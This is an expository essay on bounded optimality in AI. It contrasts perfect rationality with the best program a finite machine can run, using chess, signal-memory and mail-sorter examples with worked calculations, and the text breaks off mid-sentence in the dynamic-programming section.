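# Resource-bounded rationality: choosing the best program a machine can run

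## Why ideal rationality cannot be the standard for a real machine

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents that have limited computing time and memory. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program or a person. It is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware could run would score higher in the same environment. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s in response to problems with an older, simpler standard, which says that a rational agent always takes the best action available. Similar ideas exist in economics, game theory and psychology.

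### Expected utility

Decision theory gives "best action" an exact meaning. An action can lead to several outcomes, x₁ to xₙ. Each outcome has a utility u(x), a number for how good it is, and a probability p, for how likely it is if the agent takes that action. The expected utility of the action is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

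Tournament chess has a ready-made utility scale: one point for a win, half a point for a draw, and nothing for a loss. Suppose a player is choosing between a quiet move and a sacrifice. She thinks the quiet move wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws, so it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 points. She gives the sacrifice a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, which comes to 0.65 points, so she should sacrifice despite the risk of losing.

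The usual argument for this rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a version of it. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Suppose also that whenever she ranks one gamble between two others, she is indifferent between the middle one and some mixture of the other two, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of them she prefers. Then outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

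Perfect rationality means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, without counting the computation needed to find it. A perfectly rational agent can still be wrong about what her opponent will do, because her probabilities are her own, but in matters of logic she must be close to omniscient. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what she already knows, so the theory requires her to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Similarly, the rules of chess settle whether a given position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play on both sides, so a perfectly rational player who knows the rules should know the answer. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of computing. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not show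 it.

### Chess with the clock running

In a chess tournament, each player has limited thinking time and loses if it runs out, whatever the position on the board. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian consider an ordinary personal computer playing human grandmasters under this rule, trying to score as many points as it can.

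Minimax search finds the best move against a perfect opponent. It follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", pointed out that for chess this would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

The number of positions a computer must examine grows rapidly as it looks further ahead. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in every position and the computer examines a million positions a second. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining 30⁴ or 810,000 positions, which takes less than a second. Looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million positions, which takes about twelve minutes. Looking eight moves ahead means examining 656 billion, which takes more than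 a week. A computer thirty times as fast could look one move further in the same time.

One can still write the program. It is short and correct, and it would print the right move if left running for long enough. But a computer running it does not play that move, because its time on the clock runs out while it is still searching. Russell and Subramanian use the term agent function for the mapping from everything an agent has perceived so far to its action at each moment. The agent function of this program on this computer is that of a player who never moves and loses on time. Russell and Subramanian also claim, without proving it, that no program could make the computer play as the perfectly rational agent would.

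Ideal rationality is achievable in a trivial environment. In noughts and crosses, for example, a computer can store the right reply to each of the few thousand positions. Most environments of interest are too complex for this. Russell (2017) remarked in *Defining Intelligence* that nobody can maximize utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny part of the world where the rules are known and everything is visible.

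### Four standards

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality that are easy to confuse. Under each standard, the agent or its designer picks the best option, but the standards differ in what the options are.

A perfectly rational agent chooses among actions at each moment. The definition of perfect rationality does not include the machine, so the ideal chess player is the same for a pocket calculator as for a supercomputer.

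A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. The full minimax program qualifies, though Russell and Subramanian suggest it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They think AI research had mostly worked to this standard. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that early research should settle what programs could do in principle before what they could do in practice. The resulting method was to write a program that was correct in principle, then speed it up and approximate. Russell and Subramanian doubt that this method leads to the right design. They believe, but say they have not proved, that a design that is right given endless time may be a poor starting point for one that has to be good in three minutes.

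A natural fix is to optimize the thinking itself. A chess program's computations are steps such as expanding a position and evaluating the replies, and some steps are more useful than others. For example, working out how to punish a reply that no sensible opponent would make is rarely useful. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. An agent with metalevel rationality does this perfectly. For each decision, it performs the sequence of computations that leads to the best action it could reach in the time available.

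Rough versions of metareasoning work well in practice, and Russell reports very good results from using it to steer the search in game-playing programs. As a standard, however, metalevel rationality has the same problem as ideal rationality, because choosing the computations is itself a computation, and so is choosing how to choose them. This choice takes up some of the program's three minutes and is often harder than the original chess problem. Some of the short searches that fit into that time will happen to find the best move, but to pick one of these every time, the program would more or less have to know the best move already.

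Under bounded optimality, the choice is among programs. Suppose the computer, the tournament rules and the population of opponents are fixed. If the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number about twenty million digits long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but some play legal chess, and at least one of these has an expected score that no other program beats, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest member. The computer is bounded-optimal if it runs such a program, and several may tie for the best score. The great advantage of bounded optimality over the other standards is that some program always meets it. Knowing that a best program exists does not help to find it, and Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to announce which one it is.

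Judging programs instead of actions changes what counts as a mistake. The best program will sometimes play a move that a longer search would have rejected. That is not a fault if every rival that spends the extra time there runs short of time later and scores worse over the whole tournament. A different program may be best if the thinking time is doubled or the grandmasters are replaced with beginners. Russell concludes from this that the notion of a rational *action* makes no sense for a bounded system. An agent that cannot calculate what it should do cannot find out by asking what it should do in that case. The sensible question is how to configure the agent so that it does best on average across the decisions it will face.

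The designer has to choose the program, and so takes on much of the difficulty. The designer doesn't face the agent's deadline for acting, but finding the program may take far more computation than running it ever will.

### Simon, Good and Horvitz

In 1955 Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with behaviour that is possible given the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, looks at its options one at a time, and takes the first that is good enough. A chess player might decide that any move that wins a pawn will do, and play the first one she finds. Russell and Subramanian (1995) grant that this describes many real decision-makers, but object that it does not provide a general method for designing agents. For certain problems theorists could calculate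 the best aspiration level, but only for a fixed agent design, and they did not settle whether a different design would do better.

The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, so a real agent has reason to limit both. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary, "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Good and Simon kept expected utility as the ultimate standard in their early writings.

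It is not quite clear which of the four standards type II rationality is. Russell and Subramanian read it as metalevel rationality because Good's examples, including chess, are about finding the right deliberation for each decision. They accept that Good and Simon may have meant the choice of a whole design. The two readings are equivalent if the designer is building an agent for one decision in one situation.

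The term "bounded optimality" goes back to Eric Horvitz, who worked on computer-aided medical decisions at Stanford. In 1987 he used it to mean getting the most value out of computation, given the problems one expects and one's limited resources for reasoning. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013), the online reissue of a paper from the 1980s, shows the motive. A diagnostic program may have to combine many interrelated symptoms and diseases, and in the worst case no fast method is known for calculating the exact probabilities. An approximation that is sure to be somewhat off can then have a higher expected utility than the exact calculation, because waiting can harm the patient. Russell and Eric Wefald applied the term to the choice of a program in 1991, and Russell and Subramanian defined it formally in 1995.

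### Some concepts from the theory of computation

We need a model of a machine to say anything exact about the best program for it. The most general model is the Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. Given enough steps, it can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. A finite automaton is much weaker because it has no tape. It has a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them as inputs arrive, so its current state is its only memory. Strictly speaking, a personal computer with a fixed memory is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states.

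Theorists compare programs by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input. A running time is O(n²), read "big O of n squared", if it stays below some fixed multiple of n² for all large enough n. The notation ignores the size of that multiple, so using a computer thirty times as fast leaves the growth rate unchanged. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time is O(nᵏ) for some fixed power k. The chess search above does not, because looking d moves ahead takes about 30ᵈ steps, which grows exponentially with d. Chess on its ordinary board is a single finite problem, so it has no growth rate unless something is allowed to vary, such as the depth of the search or the size of the board.

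P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program only has to check 44,850 pairs. But for problems of this kind, nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

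NP-hardness concerns methods that work on every instance, so a single instance, even a huge one, may still be solvable. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003. Fourteen months later, researchers proved that no shorter one existed. The proof took computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, and it did not make the general problem of finding the shortest round trip any easier.

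It is still unknown whether P equals NP, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow confirmed on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Two results from that autumn came close to the question without settling it. In October the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat existing solvers in practice; a better growth rate does not guarantee a faster program. In November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations built from additions and multiplications. Such computations may be much weaker than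 ordinary ones, Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), so the result does not carry over to P and NP. An NP-hard problem therefore has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and has none at all if P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, but it does not necessarily take exponential time.

The case against perfect rationality would hold even if P equaled NP. A polynomial-time method would still take a certain number of steps, and a chess computer can carry out only so many before its time runs out.

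## How a machine fixes the set of possible behaviours

The same program can behave differently on two machines. A chess program that moves quickly enough on a fast computer may run out of time and lose on a slow one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define the behaviour, the program and the machine separately before defining the best program.

### Agents, environments and machines

Time runs in steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives a percept oₜ, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, and produces an action aₜ. Its agent function f gives the action at each step:

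aₜ = f(o₀, o₁, …, oₜ)

The environment has a state xₜ, with a fixed starting state x₀. What the agent perceives depends on the state through a perceptual filter fₚ, which may let only a small part of it through. The next state depends on the present one and on the agent's action, through a transition function fₑ:

oₜ = fₚ(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = fₑ(aₜ, xₜ)

These rules are deterministic. A designer who is unsure what the agent will meet represents that uncertainty as a probability distribution over deterministic environments. Russell and Subramanian say that none of their results depends significantly on this. They also place the machine outside the environment, so nothing that happens there can damage or reprogram it, though some real computers can be affected in these ways.

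The machine M is a fixed interpreter. It takes a program l, an internal state iₜ (the contents of its working memory) and the current percept. It runs the program for one time step and returns a new internal state and an action:

(iₜ₊₁, aₜ) = M(l, iₜ, oₜ)

The machine can run only a finite number of instructions in one time step, though that number may be in the millions. If the program has not reached a decision when the step ends, its unfinished work stays in the internal state and the machine outputs a null action or repeats its last one. The internal state is also the program's only record of past percepts, so a percept that left no trace in it cannot affect what the program does later.

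The language L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. In the broadest case, it contains every bit pattern that fits in the program memory. A designer can also use a narrower language, as Russell and Subramanian do when they build programs out of ready-made decision rules.

Now take a program l, start it in its initial internal state, feed it a sequence of percepts and write down the action at each step. Doing this for every possible sequence gives a complete agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). The feasible set contains every agent function that some program produces on this machine:

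Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

To compare programs we need a score. A utility function U assigns a number to a whole history of environment states. The value V(l, M, E) of a program is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in the environment E. If there are several possible environments E₁, E₂ and so on, with probabilities p(E₁), p(E₂) and so on, then E stands for the whole collection and the value is the weighted average:

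V(l, M, E) = p(E₁)V(l, M, E₁) + p(E₂)V(l, M, E₂) + …

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

Here "argmax" means the program that maximizes V. Perfect rationality is defined the same way, except that the maximum is over all agent functions, including those outside Feasible(M).

### An agent that has to remember one signal

Suppose an agent sees a signal, 0 or 1, at every step and has to output the *previous* signal. The first signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each later one repeats the one before it with probability 0.8. The agent's score is the fraction of its outputs that are correct, not counting the first, when there is no previous signal. Each possible sequence of signals is one environment. For example, the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064.

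Consider first a machine without memory. Its internal state never changes, so its output can depend only on the signal it is receiving now. A program for it has to fix one output for the signal 0 and one for the signal 1, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 programs:

| Program | Output when it sees 0 | Output when it sees 1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
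| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invert | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Copying the current signal is right whenever the signal has not changed, which happens 80% of the time, so copying is the bounded-optimal program for this machine. The ideal agent scores 1.0 because it has already perceived the previous signal and only needs to output it. Its agent function is well defined but is not in the feasible set, because the machine has nowhere to store the previous signal.

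If the machine gains one bit of memory, a program has to fix an output and a new bit to store for each of the four combinations of current signal and stored bit, which gives 4⁴ = 256 tables. Each table can start with either value in memory, so there are 512 programs. One of them outputs the stored bit and then stores the current signal. It is right every time, so the ideal is now feasible.

Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) study agents of this form in *My Brain is Full*, where a program maps a percept and a memory state to an action and a new memory state. They note that the value of the best program can only improve as memory increases, until there is enough for the optimum. This is because a larger machine can run any program that a smaller one can and leave the extra memory unused.

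How much one bit of memory improves the best program depends on the environment. *Learning from Scarce Experience* describes a cart that does best by shuttling between the two ends of a track, picking up its load at the left end. One bit is enough to control the cart perfectly, and without it even the best program does much worse. The best memoryless program can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with memory, according to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016). However, memory adds nothing if the current percept reveals everything that matters about the state. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who can see the board can choose well without knowing the order of the earlier moves.

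An agent can also keep its memory outside the machine. If our memoryless agent could see a lamp and switch it on and off, the lamp would serve as the missing bit, and the agent could score 1.0 without any change to its hardware.

### Right answers at the wrong time

A function is computable if some program *eventually* returns the right output, but an agent function is feasible only if some program returns it at the right step. A contributor to Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where the right decision is little use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach.

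We can put numbers on this in the signal example. Suppose a machine has plenty of memory but is so slow that each correct answer comes out d steps late. The output at any step is then the answer to an earlier question. It is still correct if the signal has the same value as it had d steps before, which happens with probability

½(1 + 0.6ᵈ)

The 0.6 is the difference between the chance of a repeat and the chance of a change, 0.8 − 0.2. With a delay of one step the agent scores 0.8, no better than the memoryless copier. With a delay of two steps it scores 0.68, and with a delay of ten steps 0.503, about the same as always answering 0. In all these cases the program computes every answer correctly, so it would pass the usual test in computer science, which is whether a program returns the correct output for each input.

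Russell and Subramanian conclude that the set of feasible agent functions is much smaller than the set of computable ones. They also point out that the action that follows a percept may be a response to much earlier percepts rather than to that one.

### Counting programs and agent functions

The first section gave the number of programs for a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. The arithmetic is as follows. A megabyte is 2²⁰ bytes, so 8 megabytes are 2²³ bytes. Each byte has 8 bits, which makes 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible patterns is 2 multiplied by itself 67,108,864 times:

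2^(2²⁶)

These programs produce only a tiny fraction of the possible behaviours, even if the agent receives only binary signals and gives binary outputs. After one signal there are 2 possible histories, after two signals there are 4, and so on, for a total of 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁶ = 2²⁷ − 2 histories over 26 steps. An agent function's output can be set separately for each history, so there are 2^(2²⁷ − 2) agent functions for these 26 steps. That is about a quarter of the square of the number of programs, so the machine can produce less than one in 10^(20,000,000) of these functions.

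This is also why a designer cannot usually avoid the problem with a lookup table, which would store the right action for every history, worked out in advance, so that the agent never has to calculate anything. Such a table rarely fits in memory. At one bit per history, a table for binary signals fills all 8 megabytes after 25 steps, and each further step doubles its size. Lusena and colleagues note that the number of histories grows exponentially in decision problems generally, so storing a policy as a table of histories is infeasible. The definition of bounded optimality does allow lookup tables, and one may well be the best program if it fits and the machine can look things up fast enough.

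The one-bit program for the previous signal works for any number of steps because it treats all histories that end in the same signal alike. A good program for a small machine has to group histories in this way, but the groupings that fit on the machine may combine histories that call for different actions. For example, the memoryless copier gives the same answer after 0, 1 as after 1, 1, although the two histories call for different answers.

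### Why a best program exists, and why it need not be unique

L_M is finite, so at least one program in it has the top score, as with the chess computer in the first section. An infinite set of programs may have no best one. For example, a machine with unlimited memory might be able to run programs that score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, each longer than the last, and then for every program there would be another with a higher score.

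Several programs can share the top score. On the one-bit machine, a program can also be right every time by storing the opposite of each signal and then outputting the opposite of the stored bit. Both methods work whichever bit is in memory at the start, because the first output does not count. So 4 of the 512 programs score 1.0. They produce two agent functions, which differ only in the first output.

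Russell describes the best programs as one program or "some small equivalent class". On a large machine, the class may be small only relative to the number of programs the machine can hold. If a best program for the 8-megabyte computer never reads the last thousand bits of its memory, those bits can take any values, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs with the same behaviour. It would therefore be more accurate to say *a* bounded-optimal program than *the* bounded-optimal program.

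### A best program need not reason

The best program for the memoryless machine outputs whatever input it receives. It has no utility function, does not represent the probability 0.8, and never compares expected utilities. The designer used all of these to choose the program, but the program does not have to contain them. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, and use it to define the designer's problem. Some agents may contain an explicit copy of it, but the definition does not require one.

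They take the same view of reasoning and judge an agent only by its actions, so an agent that never reasons can still count as rational. This was partly to leave room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that systems can do the right thing without planning or logical inference. If planning raises a program's expected score by more than the time spent planning lowers it, that is a reason to prefer the program. Otherwise a simpler program should be better.

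This is consistent with a more recent theorem that might seem to count against it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals, including goals with several stages, in an environment they can fully observe. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on goals with enough stages, its policy must contain an accurate model of the environment. ("Policy" is the usual machine learning term for an agent function.) The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. It implies that someone could recover a model from the agent's choices, but does not show whether the program uses that model to plan. It also does not apply to a program with a single narrow task, such as our copier.

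### Where the probabilities come from

Copying is the best memoryless program because signals usually repeat. If they repeated with probability 0.2, inverting would score 0.8 and copying 0.2. If they repeated with probability 0.5, all four programs would score 0.5. A designer who treated every sequence of signals as equally likely would expect this second case, and so would have no reason to prefer any of the four. The best program therefore depends on the distribution of environments as well as on the machine.

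This is a small instance of a no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number from 0 to 18, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that agree with these observations, and for each of the 19 possible values, exactly 19¹⁵ of them map 0 to that value. If all functions are equally likely, every guess about the value at 0 has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, including 0, which most people would guess.

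Ebtekar and colleagues show that the designer can't remove this difficulty by learning from earlier problems which functions to expect. Which function comes next is itself an unknown function of the problem's number, so the same count applies to it. Some assumption therefore has to come from outside the data. They propose favouring predictions that come from short programs.

David Wolpert proved the first theorems of this kind. His later survey, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), explains them through a formula for the performance of a search algorithm. The formula multiplies the algorithm's performance on each problem by the probability of that problem and adds up the results, as in the weighted average in V. A good algorithm does well on the problems that are likely to come up, but does worse on others as a result. For example, suppose one algorithm looks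 for the lowest point of a landscape by walking downhill, and another looks for it by walking uphill. Averaged over all possible landscapes, the two perform equally well.

Few people believe that all landscapes are equally likely, and Wolpert does not recommend that they should. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider a finite set of equally likely functions. All algorithms tie on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always gives another function in the set. Very few sets have this property, and Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to. In a real landscape, nearby points tend to have similar heights, and a random shuffle destroys this pattern. But Wolpert is right that knowing the distribution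 isn't uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because it leaves open what the distribution is.

Programs can also differ in performance without an assumption about probabilities. The theorems are about guessing what one has not yet observed, but our one-bit program doesn't have to guess, and it scores 1.0 on every possible sequence of signals. Wolpert compares search algorithms by how many different points they have examined and ignores how long they took to choose them. On a real machine with a deadline, a program that wastes less time could examine more points and so do better even on uniformly random landscapes.

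The best program depends on the assumed distribution of tasks, but a small error in that distribution need not ruin the choice. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that general competence only makes sense relative to a distribution of tasks and a budget of resources, and proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent lose it. His definition uses pass marks, however, and a tiny change can push an agent below one. An expected score is more stable. Suppose a chess program is the best one for a certain population of opponents, and 1% of them are then replaced. A game is worth between 0 and 1 points, so no program's expected score per game can change by more than 0.01. The old program is therefore at most 0.02 points per game worse than the new best one.

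Which program is best can still change abruptly. If the probability of a repeated signal drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the best memoryless program switches from copying to inverting, although a designer who kept the copier would lose only 0.02. A larger error in the designer's estimate can lose much more. If the designer expected a probability of 0.8 and the truth is 0.2, the copier scores 0.2 when the inverter would have scored 0.8.

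### Does this standard excuse bad hardware?

The memoryless copier is bounded-optimal even though it gives a wrong answer one time in five on a task that needs one bit of memory. Similarly, a pocket calculator that plays terrible chess may be running the best chess program it can run. Should a standard of rationality count either of them as fully rational?

Philosophers face a similar choice when they set standards of rationality for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes proposals that change the standard to suit limited agents from proposals that keep it and accept that limited agents fail to meet it. One argument for changing the standard is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. The worry is that an agent could then meet any standard by being limited enough.

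I think the best reply is that bounded optimality grades the program, and that the value V is still there to grade the machine. *Utility* does not depend on the hardware, so one can compare the best achievable scores of two machines directly. The memoryless machine can reach 0.8 and the one-bit machine 1.0, so the extra bit is worth 0.2. An agent's shortfall from the ideal then splits into two parts:

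(ideal score − best score on this machine) + (best score on this machine − agent's score)

If the memoryless machine runs the program that always outputs 0, it scores 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the ideal. A better program would recover 0.3 of this, and recovering the other 0.2 would require better hardware. The agent can't change its program or its hardware, but a designer can. This fits the argument in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. A designer who could easily have added the bit chose the machine poorly, even if they chose the best program for it.

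A machine's limits can be so restrictive that even its bounded-optimal program is useless. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) model policies as programs of limited length that must choose each action within a limited number of steps. This step limit may grow with the input size n. They prove that if one limit grows sufficiently faster than another, such as n³ compared with n², there is a task where some program within roughly the larger limit is optimal and every program within the smaller one is arbitrarily worse.

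They also trained neural networks that repeat the same block of computation several times before acting, which lets a network compute for longer without getting larger. Across 31 tasks, more repetitions generally improved performance, though in many puzzle tasks the benefit peaked at about five repetitions. The networks also did better on unfamiliar, longer tasks than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters. This is only indirect evidence about the best achievable programs, because training may fail to find them. Some of the improvement may also have occurred because longer computations are easier to train.

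The split is meaningful only if we describe the machine independently of the program it runs. If we treated the rule "always output 0" as part of the memoryless machine's wiring, L_M would contain only one program. That program would be the best by default, and the entire shortfall of 0.5 would count as a fault of the hardware. Any agent could be made bounded-optimal in this way. Whether the rule belongs to the machine depends on what the designer could actually change.

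## Building a provably best program for a mail sorter

An automated mail sorter scans the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it is still working on one letter when the next arrives, it jams. Russell and Subramanian construct a bounded-optimal program for a simplified sorter and prove that no other program of the same kind scores higher. Bernhard Boser, who had worked on a real system that read addresses with a single neural network on a chip, suggested the example.

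Each letter is a separate decision problem, which Russell and Subramanian call an episode. The episode begins when the letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it somewhere. The next letter is a random draw that does not depend on what happened to the last one, and the total score is the sum of the letters' scores. A program that does better on the average letter therefore does better over the whole day.

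The machine has a set of ready-made decision rules, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule recommends a bin for the letter. The designer needs to know only a rule's run time t and its quality q, the expected utility of following its recommendation. If the right bin is worth 1 and a wrong bin 0, q is the fraction of letters for which the rule recommends the right bin.

A program is a fixed sequence of rules, which the machine runs one after another on the same scanned image. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the machine acts on the recommendation of the best rule it has finished. Three rules give only 15 programs that do not repeat a rule. This set, L_M, is tiny compared with the set of all bit patterns that would fit in a chip's memory, and its small size makes a proof possible.

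### When the time available is known

Suppose first that the next letter always arrives after the same number of seconds. The machine gains nothing by acting early or late. The best program is then the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish before the deadline (Theorem 1). Running other rules first would be pointless because the machine would discard their answers.

There may instead be no deadline but a fixed penalty c for every second, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. The machine then runs its whole sequence, and the program's value is the quality of its best rule minus c times the total run time. The best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest value of q − ct (Theorem 2), because any other rule in the sequence would add run time without improving on the best rule's answer.

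Russell and Subramanian use three rules as an example. Written as (quality, seconds), they are:

- rule 1: (0.2, 2)
- rule 2: (0.5, 5)
- rule 3: (0.7, 7)

If the deadline is 6 seconds, rule 2 is the best program because rule 3 would not finish in time. If there is instead a penalty of 0.05 per second, the three rules are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so rule 3 is best.

### When the next letter may arrive at any moment

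In a real sorting office, letters arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose the designer knows only P(t), the probability that the next letter has arrived by time t. When the letter arrives, the machine receives a signal, which Russell and Subramanian call a herald, and immediately acts on the best answer it has, so the simplified sorter never jams. They leave aside the harder case in which no signal comes and the agent has to guess when to stop. Their example is a researcher who could publish a paper now or keep improving it and risk being scooped.

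With a random deadline it can pay to run several rules, because a quick rule provides an answer in case the letter gets little time. Let the rules in a sequence have qualities q₁, q₂, …, qₘ in increasing order, and let Tᵢ be the time at which the i-th rule finishes, which is the sum of the first i run times. The machine uses the answer of rule i if the deadline falls between Tᵢ and Tᵢ₊₁. The value of the sequence is therefore

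V = q₁[P(T₂) − P(T₁)] + q₂[P(T₃) − P(T₂)] + … + qₘ[1 − P(Tₘ)]

If the deadline comes before even the first rule has finished, the machine has no answer and scores 0.

This example uses the three rules above and a deadline that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. If the program runs rule 1 and then rule 2, rule 1 finishes after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between these times, and a 30% chance that it falls later. The program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

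One can also compute this value from the program's *performance profile*, a graph of the quality of its answer against the time at which it is interrupted. For rule 1 followed by rule 2, the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 for the next 5 and 0.5 after that. When all deadlines in a range are equally likely, the program's value is the area under its profile divided by the length of the range. Here the area is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and dividing by 10 gives 0.25 again. If one program's profile is never lower than another's, that program is at least as good for any distribution of deadlines.

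Rule 2 alone also scores 0.25, since it has a 50% chance of finishing and a quality of 0.5. Adding rule 3 at the end of either program changes nothing because rule 3 would finish after 10 seconds, so four programs tie for the best score. The tie between rule 2 alone and rule 1 followed by rule 2 is a coincidence. Each rule has a quality of exactly 0.1 per second of run time, so the benefit of an early answer from rule 1 exactly cancels the loss from delaying rule 2.

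Raising the quality of rule 1 from 0.2 to 0.3 breaks the tie. Running it before rule 2 then scores 0.30, while running it before rule 3 scores 0.28. The table gives the values of all sequences in which quality increases. The last column is for a machine twice as fast, on which the rules take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds.

| Sequence of rules | Original qualities | Rule 1 raised to 0.3 | Raised, machine twice as fast |
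|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

### A faster machine needs a different program

On the faster machine, the best program is rule 1 followed by rule 3, with a value of 0.49. The best program on the slower machine, rule 1 followed by rule 2, has a value of only 0.40 on the faster one. A designer who upgraded the chip but kept the old program would gain 0.10 from the faster hardware and miss another 0.09 from switching programs.

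The reason is that rule 3 is accurate but slow. On the original machine, a program that runs rule 1 first finishes rule 3 after 9 seconds, when there is only a 10% chance that the letter is still waiting. On the faster machine, it finishes after 4.5 seconds, when the chance is 55%. Rule 2 is no longer worth running, because the time is better used to get to rule 3 sooner.

The best program changes well before the machine's speed doubles. On a machine k times as fast as the original, for k of at least 1, rule 1 followed by rule 2 is worth 0.5 − 0.20/k, and rule 1 followed by rule 3 is worth 0.7 − 0.42/k. These values are equal at k = 1.1, so the switch happens once the machine is more than 10% faster. Just past that point the two programs are almost equally good, and the loss from keeping the old one grows gradually as the machine gets faster.

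Rule 3 is the most accurate of the three rules and would be the one to use if computation took no time. On the original machine, however, it does not raise the best score.

### Finding the best sequence without trying them all

A designer can easily compare every sequence of three rules, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with the number of rules. Russell and Subramanian first show that most sequences can be ignored. A rule that runs after a better one never changes the answer and only delays the rules after it, so the designer can delete it without loss. The designer can also delete a rule that runs before one that is both better and faster. The designer then only has to decide which rules to include, since they always run in order from worst to best. With 40 rules, that still leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possibilities.

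Adding the highest-quality rule to the end of a sequence never makes the program worse, because the machine keeps its earlier answer until the new one is ready. So there is always a best program that ends with this rule, even if the rule has no chance of finishing.

To search the remaining possibilities, Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, a standard method that builds the solution to a large problem out of solutions to smaller ones. It helps to rewrite the value of a sequence as

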